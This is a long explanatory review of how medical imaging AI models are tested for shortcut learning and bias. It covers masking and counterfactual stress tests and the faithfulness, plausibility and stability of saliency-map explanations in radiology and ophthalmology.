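During the pandemic, many neural networks seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent ones with explanation methods and with images from new hospitals. The explanations pointed to confounding factors instead of signs of the disease, and networks that had appeared accurate failed at the new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the team also used generative adversarial networks, models that learn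 to produce realistic images.

DeGrave and colleagues attribute the failure to how developers obtained their training data, and describe this as a nearly ideal scenario for models to learn shortcuts. The Mount Sinai figures show how this can happen. If one hospital supplied all the images with the disease and another supplied all those without it, any image feature that identified the hospital would also predict the diagnosis perfectly.

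The explanations and the external test are stronger evidence together than either is alone. A drop in performance at a new hospital can have many causes, and a heatmap that marks the edge of the image could be misleading. When a model fails the external test and its explanations also highlight areas outside the lungs, a shortcut becomes the most likely reason for the failure.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on external data do not prove that a model relies on signs of disease. Zech and colleagues give an example of a misleading cue that could be present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with this condition show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and does not yet have a tube.

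### Removing the part that matters

An examiner who suspects that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, but does not know which part, can hide the part it should rely on. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 X-rays from the public PadChest collection. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images: complete, without the lungs, without the whole rectangle around the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only the rectangle. The networks had to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (effusion).

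Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle still did well, with their lowest AUROC being 0.74, for pneumonia. A logistic regression that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the remaining strip of image contained predictive information beyond these three variables.

This shows that information about the diagnosis exists outside the lungs, but a network trained on complete images might not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested such a network on the altered images. For all five conditions, it did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs, its performance was close to chance or worse for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

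Some of these results can be explained without assuming that the model relies on the wrong cues. The heart stays visible when only the lungs are removed, and an effusion can show outside the lungs' outline. Lungs cut out against a black background are also unlike anything in the training data, and performance improved considerably when the researchers kept the surrounding rectangle. But these reasons do not explain why the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 as the researchers enlarged the black area, until none of the image remained.

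A comparison with a doctor makes the innocent explanation less plausible. A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at images from every version. In the images without the lungs or the rectangle, he found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still in view. The exact numbers mean little, because he was the only reader and found even complete images difficult without knowing the direction of the beam. Still, the networks clearly extracted information from these images that he could not.

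An external test on 22,004 images from another collection, ChestX-ray14, is harder to interpret. The networks trained on images without the lungs or the rectangle scored only 0.51 to 0.63. Reliance on local shortcuts could explain these low scores, but so could the test images, which were complete and therefore unlike the training images. The networks trained on the lungs alone were also tested on complete images and scored just as poorly, from 0.53 to 0.60.

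#### What SHAP added

Sourget and colleagues then applied SHAP, covering patches of the image and recording how the output changed. For the enlarged heart, SHAP highlighted the heart but also pacemakers. Patients with an enlarged heart are more likely to have a pacemaker, but the device does not cause or prove the condition. The model may plausibly be using pacemakers as a shortcut, but the researchers do not describe erasing or adding one to see how much the prediction changed.

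In images without the lungs, SHAP highlighted places at the edge, far from the heart, and the researchers could not clearly explain what the network was using. They point out that SHAP may miss a cue that runs through the whole collection, such as noise from a particular scanner, because it explains one image at a time.

#### The right place and the wrong feature

The same team repeated the masking with 1,345 photographs of the retina and a network that detects glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Doctors compare the pale cup at the centre of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the whole disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

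The network seemed sound at first because its performance depended on the optic disc. Its AUROC was 0.68 on complete photographs and 0.78 when it was trained and tested on the disc alone. The AUROC fell to 0.58 without the disc and to 0.44 without the rectangle around the disc. SHAP highlighted both the disc and parts of the eye's boundary where the dataset's three cameras left different traces.

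The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the photographs of patients with glaucoma. The AUROC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, which in its training images was the size of the disc. A heatmap could not have shown this, because disc size and the cup-to-disc ratio are found in the same part of the image.

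This does not prove that the network trained on complete photographs also uses disc size. Cutting out the disc marks its size with a sharp black outline, which is much easier to learn than the faint border in an ordinary photograph. Testing the network trained on complete photographs would require photographs in which the disc varies in size while the ratio stays the same.

### Did the explanations reveal anything unsuspected?

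Researchers can measure how well an explanation method works by planting a shortcut in the training images. They then know what the model has learned and can check whether the method marks it. Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that SHAP performed better than gradient methods such as Grad-CAM on medical images with shortcuts, which is why Sourget and colleagues chose it. But whoever scores such an experiment knows where the shortcut is, so a high score shows that the method can confirm a suspicion, which an examiner at a hospital may not have.

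The evidence from real cases is mixed. Zech and colleagues already had reason to suspect that their model relied on the hospital of origin, because pneumonia rates differed so much between hospitals. Their heatmaps added a specific, visible cue, the metal token. But they discovered the differences between images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department only afterwards, by looking through the images themselves. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering.

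The pacemakers in the PadChest images were a more specific finding, but they were easy to recognise, and earlier studies had already reported that networks use chest drains in a similar way. The cue at the edges of the images was unfamiliar, and the SHAP maps showed where it was but not what caused it. Explanations have so far helped most when the cue is a visible object that a doctor can name. For a cue such as noise or image processing, the examiner needs a test that changes the whole image.

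### Brightness, contrast and groups of patients

The simplest way to change a whole image is to adjust its brightness, sharpness or blur. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, made these changes in steps of increasing severity, and did the same with contrast and gamma correction, which changes the mid-tones most. They tested four types of network on chest X-rays from two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and on skin images from five sites. They reported results separately by race and sex for the X-rays and by age and sex for the skin images.

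The AUROC hardly changed in most cases. With a fixed alarm threshold, however, the share of sick patients the networks detected and the share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged often rose or fell together. This happens when an edit shifts all scores in the same direction, as a badly calibrated blood pressure monitor can shift predicted risks.

These shifts differed between groups, and Islam and colleagues report disparities for underrepresented groups such as Black patients, who make up 7% of CheXpert. AUROCs on the unaltered chest X-rays were nearly equal across groups, and even equal AUROCs would not have revealed these disparities. A hospital that uses one threshold for all patients may therefore detect a condition more often in one group than in another after only a change in exposure settings.

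Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were less affected by the edits than convolutional networks. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transformer from scratch instead of starting from a version pretrained on everyday photographs. Adding similar edits to the training images also improved robustness, particularly for one of the convolutional networks. But because developers routinely train on such edits, passing such a test is weaker evidence of robustness. A network trained on brightness changes can pass a brightness test and still fail on a new scanner, which changes an image in ways that no single adjustment reproduces.

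### Generated images of the same patient

The alternative is to use a second model to produce a counterfactual image, such as the same patient's X-ray as another scanner might have recorded it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. An encoder turns the image into hidden numbers, given the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. A decoder can rebuild the image from these numbers, the scanner type and the sex. To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep the hidden numbers, which should preserve the patient's anatomy, and change only the scanner type or the sex before decoding.

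Generated images can look realistic and still give misleading test results, so Stammel and colleagues compared them with real ones. They trained pneumonia networks on PadChest images from one manufacturer's scanners, then measured how much performance changed on generated images of the other scanner type and on real images from the other scanner, chosen to have the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases. They did the same for recorded sex. In a further experiment, they trained networks to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from three others.

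The table gives the average error of each prediction, the gap between the change in the artificial test and the change on real images. For the X-rays, the score is average precision, which is high when patients with pneumonia are ranked at the top. For the mammograms, it is the AUROC. The last column shows the best of five simple edits, such as blur or higher contrast, for each row.

| New setting | Error with generated images | Error with the best simple edit |
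|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| X-rays, male patients | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The generated images came closer than the best simple edit in five of the seven rows, even though nobody could know in advance which simple edit would be best. They also gave the right direction of change for every network in the X-ray scanner test, for 83% of networks in the test of recorded sex and for 96% of the combinations of network and scanner in mammography. The simple edits failed to show that performance improved on the IDC scanner. However, Stammel and colleagues used each simple edit at only one strength, and a better-chosen strength might have narrowed the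 gap.

For the X-ray scanners, the change on generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best simple edit. But the same experiment suggests that the test could not pick out the most robust network. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, was only 0.49. The experiment has 18 results, nine for each direction of the scanner change, which form 153 pairs. In 81 of them, the results come from opposite directions, one with a loss and the other with a gain. If the test ranked all 81 correctly and did no better than chance on the rest, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. So the test probably showed which change of scanner does harm, but little about which network it would harm most. The results for recorded sex (τ = 0.70) and for both changes at once (0.83) are more encouraging.

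The method also requires training the generator on images from the new scanner, although these images need no diagnosis. This can save a hospital the work of labelling several thousand X-rays, but the method cannot predict how the imaging model will perform on a scanner missing from the generator's training data.

### Would the prediction change with the patient's race?

Networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which doctors cannot do. A diagnostic model may therefore use race, or something that goes with it, without anyone having supplied it. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, which the journal *PLOS Digital Health* published in August 2026, offer a test for this. It checks for counterfactual invariance, which they define as

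$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(A=a),\,Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(A=a'),\,Z=z]$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's prediction, *A* is the attribute, and *Z* is everything else about the image. The expression *do*(*A* = *a*) means setting the attribute to *a* rather than observing that it equals *a*. If the equation holds for all values, changing the attribute alone never changes the expected prediction.

The test compresses each X-ray into a code, and another network shifts this code until it contains as little information about race as possible. A diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, then produces an Asian, a Black and a White version from the same code. The diagnostic model processes all three, and a paired statistical test checks whether its outputs differ.

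Ma and colleagues first checked the test's accuracy on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 simple models and counted a model as biased if changing the attribute altered its prediction in more than a fifth of cases. The test flagged 96.1% of the biased models and 22.0% of the others.

That false-alarm rate matters if most models are fair. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are biased, the test would flag about 96 biased models and 198 fair ones, so two out of three alarms would be false. The rate somewhat overstates the method's errors, since a model whose prediction changes in 15% of cases counts as fair here and an alarm about it would be reasonable. A significant result also shows only that a difference exists, and with enough images, a difference too small to affect any patient will be significant.

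The results on real X-rays look better but are weaker evidence. For 100 networks on each of two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the test flagged 96.3% and 95.7% of the strongly biased networks, and 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased. Nobody can observe the same patient with a different race, so the researchers had to estimate each network's true bias using the codes from their own generator. If the generator makes a systematic mistake, the test and the estimate will share it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is limited. Their method still has an advantage over comparing how often a model diagnoses a disease in each group, because that comparison can flag an accurate model just because the disease is more common in one group.

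### What else did the generator change?

If the diagnostic model's prediction changes when the generator changes race, that is evidence of bias only if the generator changed nothing else of medical importance. Ma and colleagues name two ways the test can fail. Some information about race may remain in the latent code, or the decoder may add something to the anatomy that the diagnostic model classifies as disease. Either failure can lead the test to find bias in a fair model or miss it in a biased one.

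In tests of the generator, a network trained to tell real X-rays from generated ones was close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Another network could distinguish real images of two racial groups almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.98), but it could barely tell converted images from real ones of the target group (0.55 to 0.59). The hidden code also lost nearly all its information about race.

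These checks show that the images look real and that the conversion works, but not that everything else in the image stayed the same. If one group's X-rays come more often from portable machines, a generator could learn to add the look of a portable machine whenever it converts an image to that group. The result would pass as a real X-ray of that group because the association is real. The check for artefacts also used only healthy patients, so it cannot show whether signs of disease survive the conversion.

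In both collections, every network that Ma and colleagues tested for pleural effusion fell into the more biased ranges. These networks may all use cues related to race, but the generator may also disturb the signs of effusion when it changes the image. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists inspect the generated images.

Stammel and colleagues face the same objection and carefully describe their change of recorded sex as a test of image variation associated with sex, which may include differences in anatomy, in how staff took the image, or in shortcuts. This ambiguity hardly matters for predicting performance on real female patients, whose images also contain those differences, but it makes it hard to tell whether the network uses sex itself.

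One useful control is to pass the image through the generator without changing the attribute. If the prediction changes, the generator caused the change. Comparing two generated versions, as Ma and colleagues do, also cancels any change the generator makes to every image, such as a slight blur. This comparison does not cancel changes that come with only one of the attributes, such as the look of images from the portable machine.

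Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to the whole approach because it explains one black box with another, so they do without a generator. For an image that the model classifies as healthy, their software finds the most similar image that the model classifies as diseased. It has already covered up parts of that second image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy image step by step towards those pixels' values, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the model's classification changes.

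Kelly and colleagues tested this method on brain scans and skin images, and report that it changed the models' predictions with smaller alterations than generators needed. Every altered pixel value can be traced to an image that the model had classified as diseased, and a doctor can confine the search to one part of the anatomy. The researchers accept that the edited image need not look like any real disease, because they want to find out what the model will classify as a tumour. If an arbitrary grey patch is enough to change the prediction, the model has a flaw, though it may seldom affect real patients. The method is also unsuited to detecting reliance on a cue such as scanner type, which no small patch contains.

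## How far can the explanations themselves be trusted?

A heatmap that marks a pacemaker is evidence about the model only if the model uses that part of the image. This property is called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what clinicians expect, and explanation stability is how little it changes when the input is slightly altered or the model is retrained.

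An explanation can be faithful to the model, plausible to a doctor, or stable without being all three. If a pneumonia model relies only on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a heatmap that highlights the corner is faithful but implausible. A heatmap that always highlights the lungs is plausible and perfectly stable but unfaithful, and a doctor looking at it would have no reason to suspect this.

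### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation of the network should change if they are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and working towards the input until no learned weights remained. After each replacement, they made new heatmaps and measured how similar these were to the originals.

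In a second test, a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while working back through the network, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in any picture without using a trained model.

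When the researchers randomised several layers, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the integrated gradients heatmap, although the signs of the attributions soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline stayed because of the baseline. If the baseline is black, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network produces a digit-shaped heatmap for a white digit on a black background.

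A method that fails this test cannot show what a network has learned. Passing is only weak evidence that a method can, because one that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold the tester sets. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the test with eight methods on chest X-rays, and guided backpropagation passed. To pass, a method's heatmaps from the randomised network had to differ from the originals more than the heatmaps of two different patients differed. This may have been an easy standard, because chest X-rays look much alike.

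The choice of images can also affect the test results. If a picture contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, so similar heatmaps do not always mean that the method is at fault. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determines the label, and guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on these too. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, but doctors' opinions would not settle the dispute.

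### Comparing heatmaps with experts' outlines

In a localisation benchmark, radiologists mark the disease on each image and researchers measure how well the heatmaps match those marks. Arun and colleagues used outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's heatmap value as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, and scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match.

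| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marked areas in earlier images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average in the third row is the same image for every patient and uses no model, yet it scored higher than seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. Part of a good localisation score may therefore come from marking where the disease usually is.

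*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. A separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings, to show how closely experts agree. One measure was the overlap, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. The other was the hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can differ widely. One heatmap had an overlap of only 0.078 and still counted as a hit.

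Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was larger for small findings and complicated shapes. For two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

Either the model or the explanation method can cause a poor match, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it, a faithful heatmap marks the tube, and the benchmark counts this as a miss. Localisation benchmarks therefore measure plausibility, and they measure faithfulness only where the tester already knows what the model uses, as with planted shortcuts.

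The networks detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heatmap lay on the device in only 35.7% of images. The networks may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill. But a wire a few pixels wide fills only a small part of one coarse Grad-CAM cell, so even a faithful heatmap would often miss the wire.

Heatmaps can match lesions even less well in three-dimensional scans, which are made up of many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 heatmaps of such scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

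Explanations can also lose their plausibility when a model is applied to other data. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma. On glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset, most heatmaps emphasised the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. This agreement disappeared on images from other sources, even where accuracy fell only slightly. A developer who has checked the heatmaps at one hospital would therefore have to check them again at another.

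### Masking features in order of importance

Masking tests faithfulness more directly. The tester ranks a patient's features by attribution, then hides them from the top down, adding one more at each step and plotting the model's output. The tester then repeats the process in reverse or random order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change sooner when the highest-ranked features are hidden first.

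The gap between the curves depends on more than the quality of the ranking. In the two-feature model, SHAP ranks lactate (25 points) above oxygen (20) for the patient with low oxygen and high lactate. Hiding lactate first, by giving it its normal value, lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 15%, and hiding oxygen next lowers it to 5%. In the reverse order, the risk falls from 50% to 20% and then to 5%. The curves therefore differ by only five points at a single step, even though the ranking is correct.

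When features are redundant, hiding one of them can leave the prediction unchanged. In the invented pneumonia model, the prediction stays at 60% when either the hospital's marker or its lettering is hidden.

In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026) used masking to test their models' explanations. The models used records from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm to predict, one month ahead, whether a patient's cancer would spread. The masking curves for breast cancer barely separated, so the test gives little support to the SHAP rankings for that cancer, even though the best breast-cancer model had an AUROC of 0.837.

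The rankings may still be right. Rugolon's team treated every monthly laboratory value and every word fragment in the clinical notes as a separate feature. Clinical notes are repetitive, so removing one mention of a symptom may have little effect on a model's performance when three others remain. Hiding all the notes at once, or all the laboratory values, would be a cruder test but easier to interpret.

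A clear separation can overstate the reliability of SHAP in particular, because SHAP values are calculated by hiding features and measuring how the model's output changes. If the test hides features in the same way, a good result partly confirms that the software calculated the values correctly.

A more basic objection is that masked inputs are unlike real ones, since no patient has a lactate of zero or a black square over the heart. The output may fall because the model has lost important information or because its training data contained no such inputs. Comparing the result with masking in a random order helps, since both curves involve the same number of hidden features, but a black square over the heart may disrupt a network's output more than one in the corner. Retraining on masked images removes this problem, but the test then evaluates a different network.

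Hospital records sometimes offer a better way to hide a test result. Rugolon and colleagues entered −1 for any laboratory test that a patient did not have in a given month, so this value was common in their models' training data. Replacing a result with −1 therefore produces a record that could exist, but it also changes the record's meaning, because a missing test suggests that no doctor saw a need for it.

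### Scoring stability

For tabular data, a common measure of stability compares the most important features before and after some change. Suppose a model's top five are lactate, oxygen, age, temperature and glucose, and after retraining they are lactate, oxygen, age, heart rate and potassium. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

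Whether 0.43 is good depends on the number of features. Two lists of five drawn at random from 17 features have an average overlap of about 0.19, but with ten features the average is 0.35, so 0.43 is hardly better than chance. The measure also ignores order, so two lists with the same features in opposite order score 1.

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, trained random forests on 683 breast-tumour samples, changing only the random seed between runs. With a simple split into training and test data, cell size ranked as the most important feature both times, but the order of the next four features differed considerably. With other ways of dividing the data, a different feature ranked first.

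This instability may come from the training of the forests rather than from the explanation method. Several measurements of the same cells are likely to be correlated, so the two forests may rely on different ones. If they do, faithful explanations of the two forests would have to differ, which could produce a low overlap.

Vos and colleagues propose training up to 400 models for each patient, each with a different random seed, and keeping the most frequent set of features. The resulting list is stable, but it describes many models, and a hospital installs only one. They also recorded the important features only from runs that predicted the patient's outcome correctly, so the list leaves out what the models relied on when they were wrong, which is what a validator most needs to know.

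### Heatmaps under noise and attack

The largest recent comparison for images is by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, using photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children and scans of the retina. They altered some images with ordinary corruption, namely lower contrast, JPEG compression, and speckle noise like that from a faulty sensor. They altered others with an adversarial attack, in which software searches for changes that lower the importance of the heatmap's highest-rated pixels while leaving the diagnosis the same. The attack could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for anyone to notice.

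The table gives their results for one network, ResNet50, on the skin images. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 0.91. The last two columns show the structural similarity between the heatmaps before and after the change, where 1 means identical.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
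| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial attack | Same diagnoses | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, was stable under lower contrast but unstable under the attack. On a different network, ConvNeXt, its similarity under lower contrast was only 0.58, so a method that is stable on one network may not be on another.

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks. For ResNet50, however, SmoothGrad's similarity is almost the same in all four rows of the table, although the changes to the image were very different and accuracy fell sharply under two of them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their heatmaps, so two runs on the same unaltered image can already differ. Much of the difference in the table may come from this randomness, and running SmoothGrad twice on each clean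 image would show how much.

The rows for compression and speckle noise are hard to interpret for any method. Accuracy fell by 14 and 18 percentage points, so the network must often have reached a different diagnosis, and a changed heatmap may correctly reflect that. Lower contrast and the attack are fairer tests of stability because the diagnoses stayed nearly or exactly the same. The attack is a worst case that no scanner would produce by accident, so it matters mainly if somebody wants to deceive an auditor.

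Which explanation method ranks best can depend on the measure used. Under ordinary corruption, Grad-CAM++ did best on structural similarity and on a new measure that compares which neighbourhoods of the image are important, but SmoothGrad did best on the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences. For vision transformers under ordinary corruption, LibraGrad better preserved the important neighbourhoods, while AttnLRP better preserved the individual pixels.

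### Why a stable explanation can still be unfaithful

If measures of explanation quality disagree, someone has to choose among them. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) assessed seven such measures by applying them to eight attribution methods on brain scans from two large collections. The researchers compared the measures with three standards: statistical maps of differences in brain tissue, associations with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' ratings. Many common measures had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence, and measures often reflected the type of network more than the quality of the explanation. The only measure that did well throughout was the stability of explanations across networks trained from different random starting points.

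This result is useful, and it makes sense because a brain region that many separately trained networks highlight probably contains a strong signal, such as the shrinkage that comes with disease. But all three standards are medical, so the study links stability to plausibility. It doesn't show whether the explanations describe the networks correctly.

An explanation method can do well on some of these properties and poorly on others. In Arun and colleagues' tests, XRAI, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels, matched the radiologists' marks best and was the most stable across retrained networks. But its heatmaps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so it failed that test on both sets of X-rays. A hospital that selected methods only by stability and localisation would still have chosen XRAI.

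An explanation can be stable across training runs and still be implausible. If a hospital's marker predicts the diagnosis throughout the training data, every retrained network may learn to use it, and a faithful method will then highlight the marker every time.

An explanation should stay the same when the model's reasoning does, and change when the reasoning changes. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* assesses both by measuring the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the heatmap. A heatmap that stays the same while the prediction changes from healthy to diseased would score badly.

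However, the prediction is only a rough guide to the model's reasoning. When the tester erases the marker from an X-ray that also has the hospital's lettering, the invented pneumonia model still predicts 60%, but the lettering now accounts for the whole rise above 10%. The lettering's SHAP value therefore correctly rises from 25 points to 50, even though the prediction stays the same.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

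Each of these tests evaluates a particular method on particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is more general, because it limits what anyone can conclude from attributions alone about how a model behaves on inputs similar to a patient's.

A hypothetical case with one feature shows the difficulty. A patient has a potassium level of 6.0 mmol/L. Among the reference patients, 80% have a level of 4.0 and 20% have 7.0.

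| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk at 4.0 | 10% | 15% |
| Predicted risk at 6.0 (this patient) | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted risk at 7.0 | 30% | 10% |
| Average over the reference patients | 14% | 14% |
| SHAP value of potassium | +6 points | +6 points |
| If potassium rises slightly above 6.0 | Risk rises | Risk falls |

Model B is dangerously wrong about high potassium, but its SHAP value is the same as model A's.

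The theorem assumes that the attributions are complete and linear, as defined earlier, which holds for SHAP values and integrated gradients. It also assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of interest. Finally, it assumes a type of model flexible enough for its output to vary freely outside that range, such as an ordinary neural network of reasonable size.

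Under these conditions, take any rule for deciding from the attributions whether a model is rising or falling near the patient. Let its specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model that it can guarantee for every such model, and its sensitivity the corresponding chance for falling models. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

No rule can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5. Asking only about very small changes in potassium does not help, because the attribution still depends on reference patients whose values are far from this patient's. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the patient but have different attributions.

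This is still a worst case, and extra knowledge can make the inference valid. For example, if the developers have built in a monotonic constraint on potassium, as Abbas and colleagues did for tumour stage, model B is impossible.

The models can also be tested directly, because the theorem limits only what can be inferred from the attributions. Running the two models at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 is enough to tell them apart. However, a few runs cannot rule out a sudden jump in a model's output between the tested values.

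*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that, even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate attribution to individual features impossible. It also proves that attribution to whole groups of features can succeed where attribution to single features fails. For a clinical model, this favours giving systolic and mean arterial pressure one joint score.

### Four criteria from FDA researchers

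Explanations can fail in many ways, so a manufacturer needs to know which tests to run first. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) propose an order. They work at the FDA, but the framework represents their own views, not the agency's policy.

| Step | Criterion | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistency (explanation stability) | Whether explanations stay similar when the image changes slightly |
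| 2 | Plausibility | Whether they match experts' annotations |
| 3 | Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether they reflect how the model reached its output |
| 4 | Usefulness | Whether clinicians do the task better or faster with them |

The first three steps need only existing data, and they eliminate poor explanations before clinicians spend time on the fourth. The framework sets no pass marks, so manufacturers would have to justify their own for each use.

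Lago and colleagues tried the first three steps on a network that finds lesions in mammograms. They used 150 computer-generated images, half with a lesion, so they knew where each lesion was. They compared two kinds of heatmap. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and records the effect on the output. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern of activity in an inner layer, whether or not that activity affects the output.

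The heatmaps varied noticeably when the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM's and had higher fidelity. When the researchers covered the area that each method marked as most important, the network's accuracy fell with Ablation CAM but not with Eigen CAM, as one would expect from how the two methods work. The researchers did not test whether the heatmaps were useful.

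Their measure of fidelity has a weakness. In one of their examples, covering the hottest area left the prediction unchanged but greatly altered the heatmap, and they take this as a sign of higher fidelity. In a masking test, the unchanged prediction would suggest lower fidelity, because either the area mattered little or another cue took over. They also accept that accuracy can fall after such changes for reasons other than a change in the model's reasoning, which is the same objection raised against masking.

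The order of the steps suits a manufacturer choosing heatmaps to show to doctors, but is risky for someone checking whether a model relies on shortcuts. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that uses patient information printed in the image background. A faithful heatmap would mark that text and score badly on plausibility. If the manufacturer drops explanations that fail the second step, plausibility, it will discard the one that revealed the fault. A validator should test fidelity first, and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a reason to examine the model.

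## What changes when the model is a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a large amount of text. Many also accept images, so a doctor can type in a case history, attach an X-ray and ask for a diagnosis.

Testers cannot check a large language model feature by feature, because its input is text with no fixed list of features. A case history can record a fever as "39.2 °C", as "burning up", or as a remark that paracetamol brought the temperature down. The output is text too, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Many LLMs also pick their words partly at random, so testers need to repeat the unaltered question to see how much the answers vary by chance.

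An LLM can also state reasons for its answer. These reasons are further output from the same model, so they need testing as much as a heatmap does.

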